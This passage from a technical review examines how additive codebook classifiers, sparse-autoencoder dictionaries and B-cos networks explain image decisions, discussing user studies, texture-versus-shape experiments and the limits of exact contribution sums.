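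On the 15 photographs in each set that the model got wrong, neither the label nor the boxes significantly affected the readers' accuracy. The study therefore provides no evidence that the boxes help doctors catch errors. Djoumessi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model's errors did no harm, but six readers and 15 photographs give only 90 judgements per condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

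Two clinicians examined 30 photographs that the model had wrongly and confidently labelled as diseased, and their findings suggest why. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, but these were too few or too slight for a diagnosis. Each box was therefore reasonable on its own even though the total was wrong.

### Predicting the output

Simulatability is the rate at which people correctly predict a model's output. If a codebook classifier displays every class score, predicting its output is trivial because the output is the class with the highest score, so an informative test has to hide the scores. In a stricter design, which Kim and colleagues describe from other researchers' work, people first study examples of the model's predictions with explanations, then predict its output for a new image without an explanation.

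Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study with 33 participants, following HIVE's approach and using photographs of birds. They compared IsoPartFormer, which encodes each part of a bird separately, with two part-based classifiers and Grad-CAM. They asked participants to pick the correct species from four candidates, predict the model's decision, and rate their confidence.

| Method | Correct species picked | Simulatability | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
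|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 2.95 | 2.32 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 2.40 | 2.54 |

IsoPartFormer came first on every measure, but the sample is small. All the percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, or three from each participant. If so, IsoPartFormer's lead over ProtoViT in simulatability is 51 correct answers to 46, which could easily be chance. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02).

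These results suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to predict, but the other two part-based classifiers don't fit that pattern. The rank correlation between claimed and actual effects was 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and only 0.11 for ProtoViT, yet participants predicted ProtoViT's decisions correctly more often. The way each method presents its parts may have mattered more than faithfulness.

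In the pilot, participants picked the correct species 57.1% of the time when IsoPartFormer was right. If about half the trials showed correct predictions, as the published percentages suggest, then participants picked the correct species in 21 to 32% of the trials in which a model was wrong, depending on the method, compared with 25% for guessing.

Other studies ask people how well they understand an explanation instead of testing their understanding. In the FaCT study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues divided 38 volunteers into ten groups and asked each volunteer to rate how clearly each of 46 sets of images showed a single concept. They showed each FaCT concept to one group with heat maps and to another without. The heat maps raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about 0.5 on a five-point scale.

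The plot of this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without heat maps. Each group had about four people, so some of those low scores were probably due to chance, and a second group might have given higher ratings even to the same pictures. More importantly, nobody had to predict what the network would do with a concept, so a high rating shows only that people believe they recognise it.

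The evidence closest to real use comes from self-driving cars. Researchers at MIT and the company Motional built CW-Net, a module inside the planner, the network that decides how the car moves. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes to recognise concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the rest of the planner must base its decisions on those concepts. CW-Net is therefore a kind of concept bottleneck model that uses named concepts instead of counts of unnamed codes.

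In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) gives the developers' account of tests with an experimental planner. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decision on the cyclist. A backup safety system had applied the brakes. The driver then became more careful around the cyclist. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this problem, because the car behaved correctly. MIT News reports that CW-Net also significantly improved predictions in larger online studies with scenes from Las Vegas, but does not give the size of the improvement.

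### Repairing a fault

Brendel and Bethge searched the ImageNet validation photographs for the patches that gave BagNet the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers often pose for photographs holding their catch, so fingers predict the label well. BagNet recognised book jackets mainly by their text, which led it to confuse them with printed T-shirts and websites.

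Finding such a fault is easier than removing it. BagNet has no code for fingers that anyone could delete. A codebook classifier might have one, and its owner could change that code's weight for "tench" without retraining. Suppose the weight is 0.8, the weight of a fish-skin code is 0.3, and all other codes count zero for "tench". Two invented photographs show what happens when the owner sets the finger weight to zero:

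| Photograph | Tench score before | Best other class | Tench score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| tench in a hand: 5 finger patches, 10 fish-skin patches | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| apple in a hand: 6 finger patches | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0 |

After the edit, the classifier labels the apple correctly but gets the tench wrong. It had learned to rely on fingers instead of giving fish skin enough weight, and removing the finger evidence doesn't increase the weight on fish skin. The linear head would need retraining, preferably with photographs of tench in water and of hands without fish. Testing the classifier on the same photographs would show whether the repair had worked.

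Setting a code's weight to zero can also have opposite effects in equivalent versions of the head. In the nine-patch zebra example, where the counts have a fixed total, grass has a weight of 0.1 in one version and −0.1 in another. Setting it to zero lowers the zebra score from 4.7 to 4.4 in the first and raises it to 5.0 in the second. An owner who wants a predictable edit should choose a reference code, such as one for plain background, and give the unwanted code the same weight.

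If the classifier uses hard assignment, deleting the code from the codebook instead moves each finger patch to its next-nearest code. A patch that moves to a code for faces gets the weight for faces. Little changes if the patch moves to another code for fingers. Large codebooks may well contain several codes for the same thing, so an owner may have to find and edit all of them.

Janusz and colleagues say an advantage of ProtoQuant is that users can neutralise a single unwanted code without retraining. Setting a code's weight to zero does remove its contribution entirely, because ProtoQuant's presence scores have no fixed total. But in their experiments, they removed codes in bulk to shorten explanations, and never removed a chosen code to correct a particular mistake. None of the user studies had participants try to repair a classifier either. The closest example is the phantom vehicle near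 the traffic cone, which Tomov says the explanation helped the researchers resolve.

### What a short explanation leaves out

An exact explanation may have hundreds of lines, more than anyone will read. A designer can simplify the classifier so that its complete explanation is short, or keep the classifier and show only part of its explanation.

The pruning experiment on birds by Janusz and colleagues shows the cost of the first option.

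| Codes kept per class | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| all | 87.8% | – |
| 50 | 85.1% | – |
| 30 | 82.8% | – |
| 10 | 67.2% | 86.1% |
| 8 | 62.7% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 78.2% |
| 1 | 31.3% | 42.0% |

Even after fine-tuning, accuracy falls quickly with fewer than eight codes per class. The middle column also shows a risk of the second option. With ten codes per class and no retraining, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, so at least a fifth of the test photographs got a different label. For those photographs, the ten highest-weighted codes of each class were not enough to produce the original decision. Displaying the ten largest contributions in each photograph might work better, but it would still leave out part of the sum.

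The retina study used the second option. A 512-pixel photograph contains roughly 3,600 overlapping squares, and the ophthalmologists saw boxes around at most 12. The training penalty helps by concentrating the evidence in a few places, but the boxes still leave out part of the calculation.

To state the share that a shortened display omits, its designer can start from each code's contribution to the lead of class a over class b:

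r_k = (w_a,k − w_b,k) × n_k

Suppose zebra leads horse by 3.2 points, there are no constants, and the display lists four codes out of several hundred:

| Line in the display | Contribution to zebra's lead |
|---|---|
| code 17 | +2.5 |
| code 88 | +1.6 |
| code 203 | −1.2 |
| code 41 | +0.9 |
| all other codes in favour of zebra | +2.8 |
| all other codes in favour of horse | −3.4 |
| total | +3.2 |

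The four listed codes add up to 3.8, which is close to the true lead, and the net omission is only −0.6. That makes the explanation look almost complete, but the hidden codes contain large amounts of evidence that nearly cancel. A better measure ignores the signs:

omitted share = Σ_hidden |r_k| / Σ_all |r_k|

Here the hidden contributions total 2.8 + 3.4 = 6.2, the same as the listed ones, so the display omits 50% of the evidence. Including the two lines for the remaining codes makes the sum exact again, but the reader can't tell from those lines what the evidence was. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead count how many concepts cover 80% of the positive contributions to a class score. That measure suits a list of reasons for a label, but it leaves out all the evidence against the label.

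The omitted share also depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the head uses. In the nine-patch example, a display that lists only stripes as evidence for the zebra score omits 23% with the original weights, 20% when every weight is lowered by 0.2, and 42% when the weights average zero. The percentage should therefore be reported with its reference too, such as grass.

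## Do ordinary vision networks also decide by adding up local features?

A codebook classifier's explanations describe its own decisions, but people often want to explain a different classifier, usually an ordinary deep network that is more accurate and already in use. If that network also adds up evidence from small patches, a codebook classifier trained on the same photographs is a fair model of it. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge argued that the popular networks of the time worked partly this way. Later experiments broadly fit their view of those networks, but several of today's best networks clearly also use the arrangement of an object's parts.

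### Four comparisons from 2019

Brendel and Bethge first correlated BagNet's class scores with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. However, any two accurate classifiers largely agree. BagNet with 33-pixel patches has a top-five accuracy of 87.6% and VGG-16 has 90.1%, so both must have the correct class among their top five guesses for at least 77.7% of photographs, regardless of how they work. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint, because it doesn't show how the networks reach their decisions.

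Their next test scrambled the images, which should not affect a network that only adds up local features. To avoid the new edges that cutting would create, they used a texture synthesis algorithm, which generates an image with the same Gram matrices as the original. An entry in a Gram matrix is

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) × F_j(p)

where F_i(p) is the value of feature i at position p. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, many of which people find hard to recognise. Part of this success is built in, because the algorithm preserves statistics of the features that this kind of network computes.

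The algorithm fails with ResNets and DenseNets, and Brendel and Bethge suggested that stronger interactions between image parts might be the reason. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, found another cause in style transfer, a closely related task. ResNets have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and let a few features dominate the Gram matrices. Removing these connections from a ResNet greatly improved the results, and adding them to a network similar to VGG made the results much worse, even when all the weights were random. A network with random weights hasn't learned to classify images, so the failure is weak evidence about how trained ResNets decide.

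To test additivity, Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each photograph with separate squares of flat colour. They compared how much the class score fell when they applied all the squares at once with the sum of the falls when they applied each one alone. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks, so even in 2019 the additive account fitted the best networks least well. The test is also lenient, because it measures a correlation. If applying all the squares together always lowered the score by three times the sum of the separate falls, the correlation would be 1, even though the effects would not add up.

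In the last comparison, the researchers masked the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of each photograph, and measured the average probability that the tested network still assigned to the predicted class. They ranked the squares using either a post hoc heat map of that network or BagNet's heat map, which used no information about the network. A lower probability means that the masked squares mattered more to the network's prediction.

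| Tested network | Best of four post hoc maps | BagNet's map, 17-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

This is strong evidence that the networks depend on many of the same regions as BagNet, because it comes from changing the image and running the networks again. It doesn't show that they add up the evidence from those regions, because a network that recognised a bird by the position of its beak relative to its eye would also fail if the tester used BagNet's map to choose what to mask and masked the beak.

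### Texture or local shape?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis, Brendel, Bethge and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2% of VGG-16's.

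Geirhos and colleagues also repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. They trained and tested networks on each version separately, with these top-five accuracies:

| Network | Original photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
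| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

After training on the repainted images, ResNet-50's answers on the conflicting images matched the shape 81% of the time, so the same architecture can rely on either kind of evidence, depending on its training. This version still reached 82.6% on the original photographs, close to the 80.3% of a BagNet whose features cover at most 17 pixels. Two networks can be about equally accurate on ordinary photographs while using quite different evidence.

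Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute how Geirhos and colleagues interpret the conflicting images. The "texture" in these images also contains colours and pieces of outline, and fills the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of evidence at a time. They shuffled the tiles of a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape, or of a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. In other tests, they smoothed away fine texture or removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy each network and a group of 20 people retained on photographs from 16 broad categories.

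| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

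Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. These networks could still decide by adding up local features, because a short piece of outline is also a local feature, and a codebook could have a code for it.

The shuffling results also don't settle whether the networks add up their features. When tiles about 75 pixels wide were shuffled, ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, but people, who do use arrangement, kept 96.5% of theirs. High accuracy on shuffled images therefore doesn't show that a network ignores arrangement, since a single tile with a dog's face is enough to recognise a dog.

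The drop to 28% with smaller tiles is just as ambiguous. Only about 2% of possible 33-pixel patches fit entirely inside a 37-pixel tile, so this shuffle would also disrupt most of the patches BagNet uses.

Networks also use different evidence for different kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images and found that it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. A codebook classifier of small patches may therefore be a better model of a network that classifies land use than of one that classifies household objects.

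Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise a further objection to the conflicting images. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Their new test, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate images of clear shapes and clear textures, and measures how highly a network ranks the correct class among all its classes. On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older test.

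Kim, Lee and colleagues also tested several sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and of DINOv2. All of them favoured shape, and the more accurate ones were more sensitive to both shape and texture. Because each test image contains mainly one kind of evidence, the test shows what a network can use, which may differ from what it uses in a photograph with both.

### The same pieces, a different object

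Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether arrangement matters, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network passes only if it labels both images correctly. A counting classifier whose patches each lay within one piece would get the same counts for both images, so it would give them the same label and could never pass. Random guessing among the nine categories passes about 1.2% of the time.

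| Network | Training | Pairs passed | ImageNet accuracy, first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 pixels | labels | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 77.8% | 75.0% |

ResNet-50 passed 16.7% of the pairs. All these scores are consistent with a set of only 72 pairs, in which case BagNet's 5.5% would be four pairs and small differences would mean little. But the gap between the two ViT-B/16 networks is far too large to be chance. They have the same basic architecture and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet one handles rearranged pieces more than three times as often as the other, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network resembles a counting classifier.

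Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention in selected layers of DINOv2 so that each patch received information only from patches at most one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the number of pairs DINOv2 passed. Letting through only information from more distant patches made little difference. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches than DINOv2 did.

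Other measurements fit this contrast. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DINOv2 preserves the two-dimensional layout of the patches through all its layers, whereas in a transformer trained on labels the layout shrinks almost to a line by layer 5. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used linear classifiers on transformer features to separate objects from their backgrounds. For most of these transformers, the classifiers still worked well after random textures replaced the original ones, so shape was enough for the task. The networks may also use texture.

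The anagrams show that DINOv2 and SigLIP can use the arrangement of local features when the features alone don't determine the label. In ordinary photographs the features alone are often enough, as BagNet's accuracy shows, so these networks may still rely heavily on them there. But an additive model of small patches leaves out the networks' use of arrangement, which affects their answers.

### Explaining one model by another

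*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading such a model can be. It compares a deep network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an extension of visual words that also records how far each descriptor lies from the typical one. The two had fairly similar average precision on boats, 77.2% for the network and 70.9% for the Fisher vectors. The heat maps put most of the network's evidence on the boat and most of the Fisher vectors' evidence on the water below it. For sheep, the network used the animal's outline, while the Fisher vectors used the texture of the wool. The heat maps are post hoc estimates, but if they are roughly right, "boat, because of the water" correctly explains the Fisher vector classifier's decision but not the network's.

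In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in language models. They asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the changes in one model's confidence after deletions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's changes. When they deleted single words instead, the second figure fell to 17%.

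Much of the agreement on answers also came from the questions themselves. The 72% fell to 50% among questions whose correct answer was "yes" and to 41% among those whose correct answer was "no". BagNet's correlation of 0.88 with VGG-16 may be inflated in the same way, since both networks tend to give the correct class a high score.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same internal steps. Training a codebook classifier to imitate a network's labels aims only at behavioural faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, therefore recommends also comparing the two models' explanations for the same inputs, such as by checking whether they share their most important features.

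Changing the image is more reliable than comparing two estimates. Suppose a codebook classifier and an ordinary network both label a photograph "zebra", each with a lead of 5 points. Repainting the grass as sand lowers the lead by 3 points in the codebook classifier but by only 0.2 points in the network. The codebook classifier's explanation correctly lists grass as its main evidence, but the experiment shows that this explanation does not apply to the network. If both leads had fallen by 3 points, the explanation would have passed one test, but the network might still combine the grass with the animal's shape in a way that no sum of local features can express.

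The two models are also likely to differ where the network is most useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple models fitted to a neural network's numerical predictions can match them closely and still miss the network's accuracy gains over simpler models. Some predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data. In image classification, the corresponding cases are photographs that the network labels correctly and the codebook classifier does not, so the codebook classifier's sum explains a different label from the one the network chose.

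A codebook classifier can establish which evidence the photographs contain. BagNet uses fingers to recognise a tench, which proves that fingers predict that label in ImageNet, and any network trained on ImageNet could have learned the same shortcut. Finding out whether a particular network did so requires an experiment on it, such as removing the fingers from the photographs and running the network again.

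Results from Chlenski and colleagues suggest that such a guess is most likely to be right when a single part of the input strongly supports the predicting model's answer. They used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a text most influenced another language model, GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the reliable cases. A codebook classifier's contributions show exactly how concentrated its evidence is, so the same check would be easy to run on images, though the pattern found in text may not hold for them.

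## Can the approach be extended to the features learned inside larger vision models?

A separate codebook classifier may not use the same evidence as the large network people want to explain, so several research groups decompose that network's own features instead. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which describes each patch by a few weighted entries from a large learned dictionary. A linear head on these entries still computes an exact sum, but the terms are no longer counts. The dictionary also never reproduces the features perfectly, so researchers must either leave part of the network unexplained or explain a modified network.

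### Several weighted entries per patch

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a patch's feature vector x into thousands of activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by a dictionary vector and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts until the sum is close to the original vector:

x ≈ u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + … + u_K v_K

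Here v_k is the k-th dictionary vector and u_k is its activation. The common TopK version keeps only the largest activations, for example 16 out of 16,384, and sets the others to zero.

A codebook is a special case of such a dictionary. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues point out in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025) that clustering and sparse autoencoders solve the same problem under different constraints. Both fit a dictionary C and a table of coefficients U to minimise ‖A − UC‖², where A contains the feature vectors. In clustering, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each patch is represented by one unscaled dictionary entry.

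Suppose a patch on the zebra's sunlit flank has an activation of 2.0 for "stripes" and 0.7 for "fur", and a patch in the shade has 0.6 for "stripes" and 0.3 for "fur". If the zebra weights are 0.9 for "stripes" and 0.1 for "fur", the first patch contributes 1.87 points and the second 0.57. A codebook would probably give both patches the code for stripes, so each would contribute 0.9 points.

The class score for the whole image is

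S_c = b_c + Σ_k w_c,k × (Σ_j u_j,k)

where the inner sum is the total activation of entry k over all patches j. We can add up the terms by entry or by patch and get the same score, so a display can still put an exact number on each patch. But a total of 6 for "stripes" may come from three patches at 2.0 or from twenty at 0.3. An auditor can no longer treat all the patches of an entry alike, and has to check whether weak activations mean the same thing as strong ones.

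The entries also allow more concept leakage. Choosing 12 of 8,192 entries can convey 127 bits about a patch, compared with 13 for a single code. The activation strengths add more information.

Using activations instead of counts does remove one ambiguity. In a codebook classifier with a fixed grid, every image has the same total count, so a constant can offset an equal shift in all the weights. Total activation varies from image to image, so a constant can't offset that shift.

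### Describing a network or replacing it

The part of the feature vector that the dictionary misses is the reconstruction error, ε. If a linear head with weights w_c reads the original features, the score is, apart from constants,

w_c · x = Σ_k u_k (w_c · v_k) + w_c · ε

A researcher who only describes the network from outside can compute every term, but the last term, the error, doesn't belong to any entry. If zebra scores 3.2 points higher than horse, the entries might account for 2.3 of those points and the error for the other 0.9, which nobody could trace to anything in the photograph.

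Even when an autoencoder leaves little variance unexplained, its error can have a large effect if it points in a direction that later layers respond to. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) selected autoencoders that left less than 15% of the features' variance unexplained. At 15%, the error is typically 39% as long as the feature vector's deviation from the average, since √0.15 ≈ 0.39.

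*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from outside to gather evidence for aviation regulators. The network, a vision transformer, locates four reference points on a runway during an aircraft's approach. A linear layer with about 1,500 weights scores every patch, and the predicted position is an average of the patches' centres, weighted by a softmax of the scores. Valentin and colleagues decomposed the patch vectors into 512 dictionary entries with K-SVD, an older alternative to autoencoders. They classed an entry as "content" if it behaved the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and as "style" otherwise.

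Almost all of the head's weight fell on content entries. This is encouraging, but a small weight can still have a large effect if the entry's activation is high, and the comparison leaves out the reconstruction error. An entry that behaves the same way across four image sources also doesn't necessarily represent the runway.

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that flags images in which the network has found too few useful features. Much like a codebook classifier with presence scores, it records only whether an entry is active, not how strongly. On an artificial test set, it needed 34 of the 512 entries to reach an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

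The alternative is to pass the network's activations through the dictionary, so that later layers receive only what the entries preserve. The error then has no effect on the score, but the result is a new model with its own accuracy and mistakes. Schrodi and colleagues build such a model from a pretrained ResNet-50. They measure how well the image's features match each of 3,000 learned concepts, keep the best matches, and pass them to a sparse linear head. On average, 42 concepts affect the scores for an ImageNet photograph, compared with all 3,000 without the selection step.

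The selection keeps only a limited number of concepts. If someone removes the strongest concept from a photograph, one that was previously left out can take its place, so the score may not fall by the amount the removed concept contributed. TopK autoencoders have the same property.

To check the concepts, Schrodi and colleagues erased the blade from a photograph of a saw. The match with the saw-blade concept fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25, so the concept responded to the blade, but about half of the match came from something else in the photograph.

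### The Concept Foundation Model

The Concept Foundation Model (*CFM*; Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to CLIP, the network that matches images with text. It uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the patch features of CLIP ViT-B/16, which has 8,192 entries, of which 12 are active per patch on average. Like FaCT, the model comes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics.

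For classification, Wittenmayer and colleagues take the maximum and the mean of each entry's activations over the image and train a linear head on the results. The means' contribution to the score is an exact sum over patches, but the maxima's contribution reflects only each entry's strongest patch.

| Classifier | Locates concepts in the image | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on CLIP's original features | – | 80.2% | 55.1% |
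| Concept Foundation Model | yes | 78.9% | 55.4% |
| DN-CBM, autoencoder on whole-image features | no | 79.5% | 55.1% |
| SALF-CBM, with a ResNet-50 | yes | 76.3% | 49.4% |

On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, using the dictionary lowers accuracy only slightly, from 80.2% to 78.9%. This doesn't show that the new classifier reaches its labels the same way as the original. At these accuracies, the two classifiers could assign different labels to anywhere from 1.3% to 40.9% of the photographs.

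The model's explanations are closest to those of a codebook classifier when it labels individual patches. In open-vocabulary segmentation, the user supplies a list of words, and the model gives each patch the word whose text vector t is most similar to the patch's reconstructed vector. Apart from a divisor that is the same for every word, the score of word t at patch j is

Σ_k u_j,k (v_k · t) + b · t

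where b is the decoder's constant. The weight of entry k for a word is v_k · t, which is the same in every image. On eight benchmarks, the average overlap with the correct regions was 41.3%, compared with 41.4% for the same features without the dictionary. The explained model therefore does this task almost exactly as well as the unexplained one.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also used the entries to steer a network that writes captions. In one caption, suppressing the "cake" entry removed the cake but kept the drink, and the reverse also worked.

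The heat maps show the patches at which an entry is active, but these are not necessarily the regions its evidence came from. CLIP's transformer layers mix information from the whole image, and the model then averages each patch's vector with those of similar patches to reduce noise. The vector of a patch on the zebra's leg may thus contain a good deal of information from the flank. *When AI reveals what it sees* (idw, 2026), a press release about the model, nevertheless states that the system shows the image regions on which its results are based. The entries overlap better with labelled object parts than those of two competing methods, but this overlap measures only where an entry is active.

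Training also arranges the entries from coarse to fine. The first group of entries must approximate the features alone, so later groups tend to encode what the first group missed. Fine entries are therefore harder to name. An entry for a leatherback turtle may represent only what distinguishes leatherbacks from other turtles, and the word closest to that difference can be misleading. To address this, Wittenmayer and colleagues look for "parent" entries that are almost always active on the same patches, and add the parents' vectors before searching for a name.

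Five people rated each of about 1,000 entries, and they found more than half of the entries mostly or completely consistent. The test of the names was less demanding. People wrote their own descriptions, and the assigned names were closer to these than randomly drawn names were.

### FaCT: an exact sum through many layers

FaCT keeps exact contributions even when many layers lie between the dictionary and the class score. It does so with B-cos layers, whose units compute

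output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where x is the input and the weight vector w has length 1. With B = 2 and an input of length 10, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 8.1 and a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.9. An ordinary linear unit would give 9 and 3. A unit can therefore respond strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, and training pushes them to do so.

For a given image, the cosine factor is a number, so we can multiply the weights by it and write the layer as W̃(x) x, a matrix times the input, although the matrix depends on the input. Several such layers in a row are equivalent to multiplying the input by the product of their matrices. B-cos layers have no constant terms, because a constant would add an amount to the score that doesn't come from any part of the input.

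Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder, also without constants, between two layers of a trained B-cos network, and later layers receive only the reconstruction. If u_j,k is the activation of concept k at position j, the class score is

S_c = Σ_k Σ_j w̃_c,j,k(U) × u_j,k

The contribution of concept k is the inner sum over positions. The weights w̃(U) depend on all the activations in the image.

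A concept's activation can likewise be written as an exact sum of pixel contributions. The encoder is linear except for its ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so for a given image the ReLU multiplies each value by either 1 or 0. Mapping these contributions is better than outlining a grid position and assuming that the evidence came from there. If a concept at a grass position drew on pixels from the zebra, FaCT's map could show this.

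In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". In another, FaCT labels a basketball photograph "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contribute to the scores for both sports, which makes the confusion understandable. An automatic naming method gave the limbs concept the name "flexible", so a concept's name can be misleading even when its contribution is exact.

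FaCT works with a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. Its dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 entries, of which 16 to 64 are active at each position. In every case, FaCT lost less than 3% in ImageNet accuracy compared with the same B-cos network without a dictionary. This comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of an ordinary one. The dictionary adds little computation. DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without it and 108 to 112 seconds with it.

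FaCT cannot explain an ordinary network already in use, because the exact sums require B-cos layers throughout. The network's owner would first have to replace it with a B-cos version.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that any piecewise linear function allows a linear split for a given image, as B-cos layers do, so an ordinary ReLU network without bias terms would also have exact contributions. The B-cos design mainly makes the resulting pixel maps easier to read.

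### Contributions that add up but do not predict removal

In a codebook classifier with a linear head, "stripes" has the same weight for the zebra class in every image, but in FaCT, removing one concept changes the weights of the others. A single B-cos unit with B = 2 can show the consequences. Suppose it computes the zebra score from two activations, 3 for stripes and 4 for a hoof, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The activation vector points in the same direction as the weight vector, so the cosine between them is 1.

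| Concepts present | Contribution of stripes | Contribution of hoof | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| stripes only | 1.08 | – | 1.08 |
| hoof only | – | 2.56 | 2.56 |

The contributions add up to the score in every row. But removing the hoof, which contributed 3.2, lowers the score by 3.92, and removing the stripes, which contributed 1.8, lowers it by 2.44. The two drops add up to 6.36, which is more than the whole score.

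A concept with no contribution can still affect the decision. Suppose the weights are 1 for stripes and 0 for grass, and the activations are 3 and 4. The cosine is then 0.6 and the score is 1.8, all of it from stripes. Without the grass, the cosine would be 1 and the score would be 3. The grass therefore lowers the score by 1.2, but the explanation would show its contribution as zero. The pixel maps have the same limitation, because a pixel with no contribution can still change the weights of other pixels.

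Tests on the cartoon birds of FunnyBirds suggest the same. The pixel contributions of a B-cos network add up exactly to its score, but their rank correlation with the effects of removing parts of the bird averaged only 0.38.

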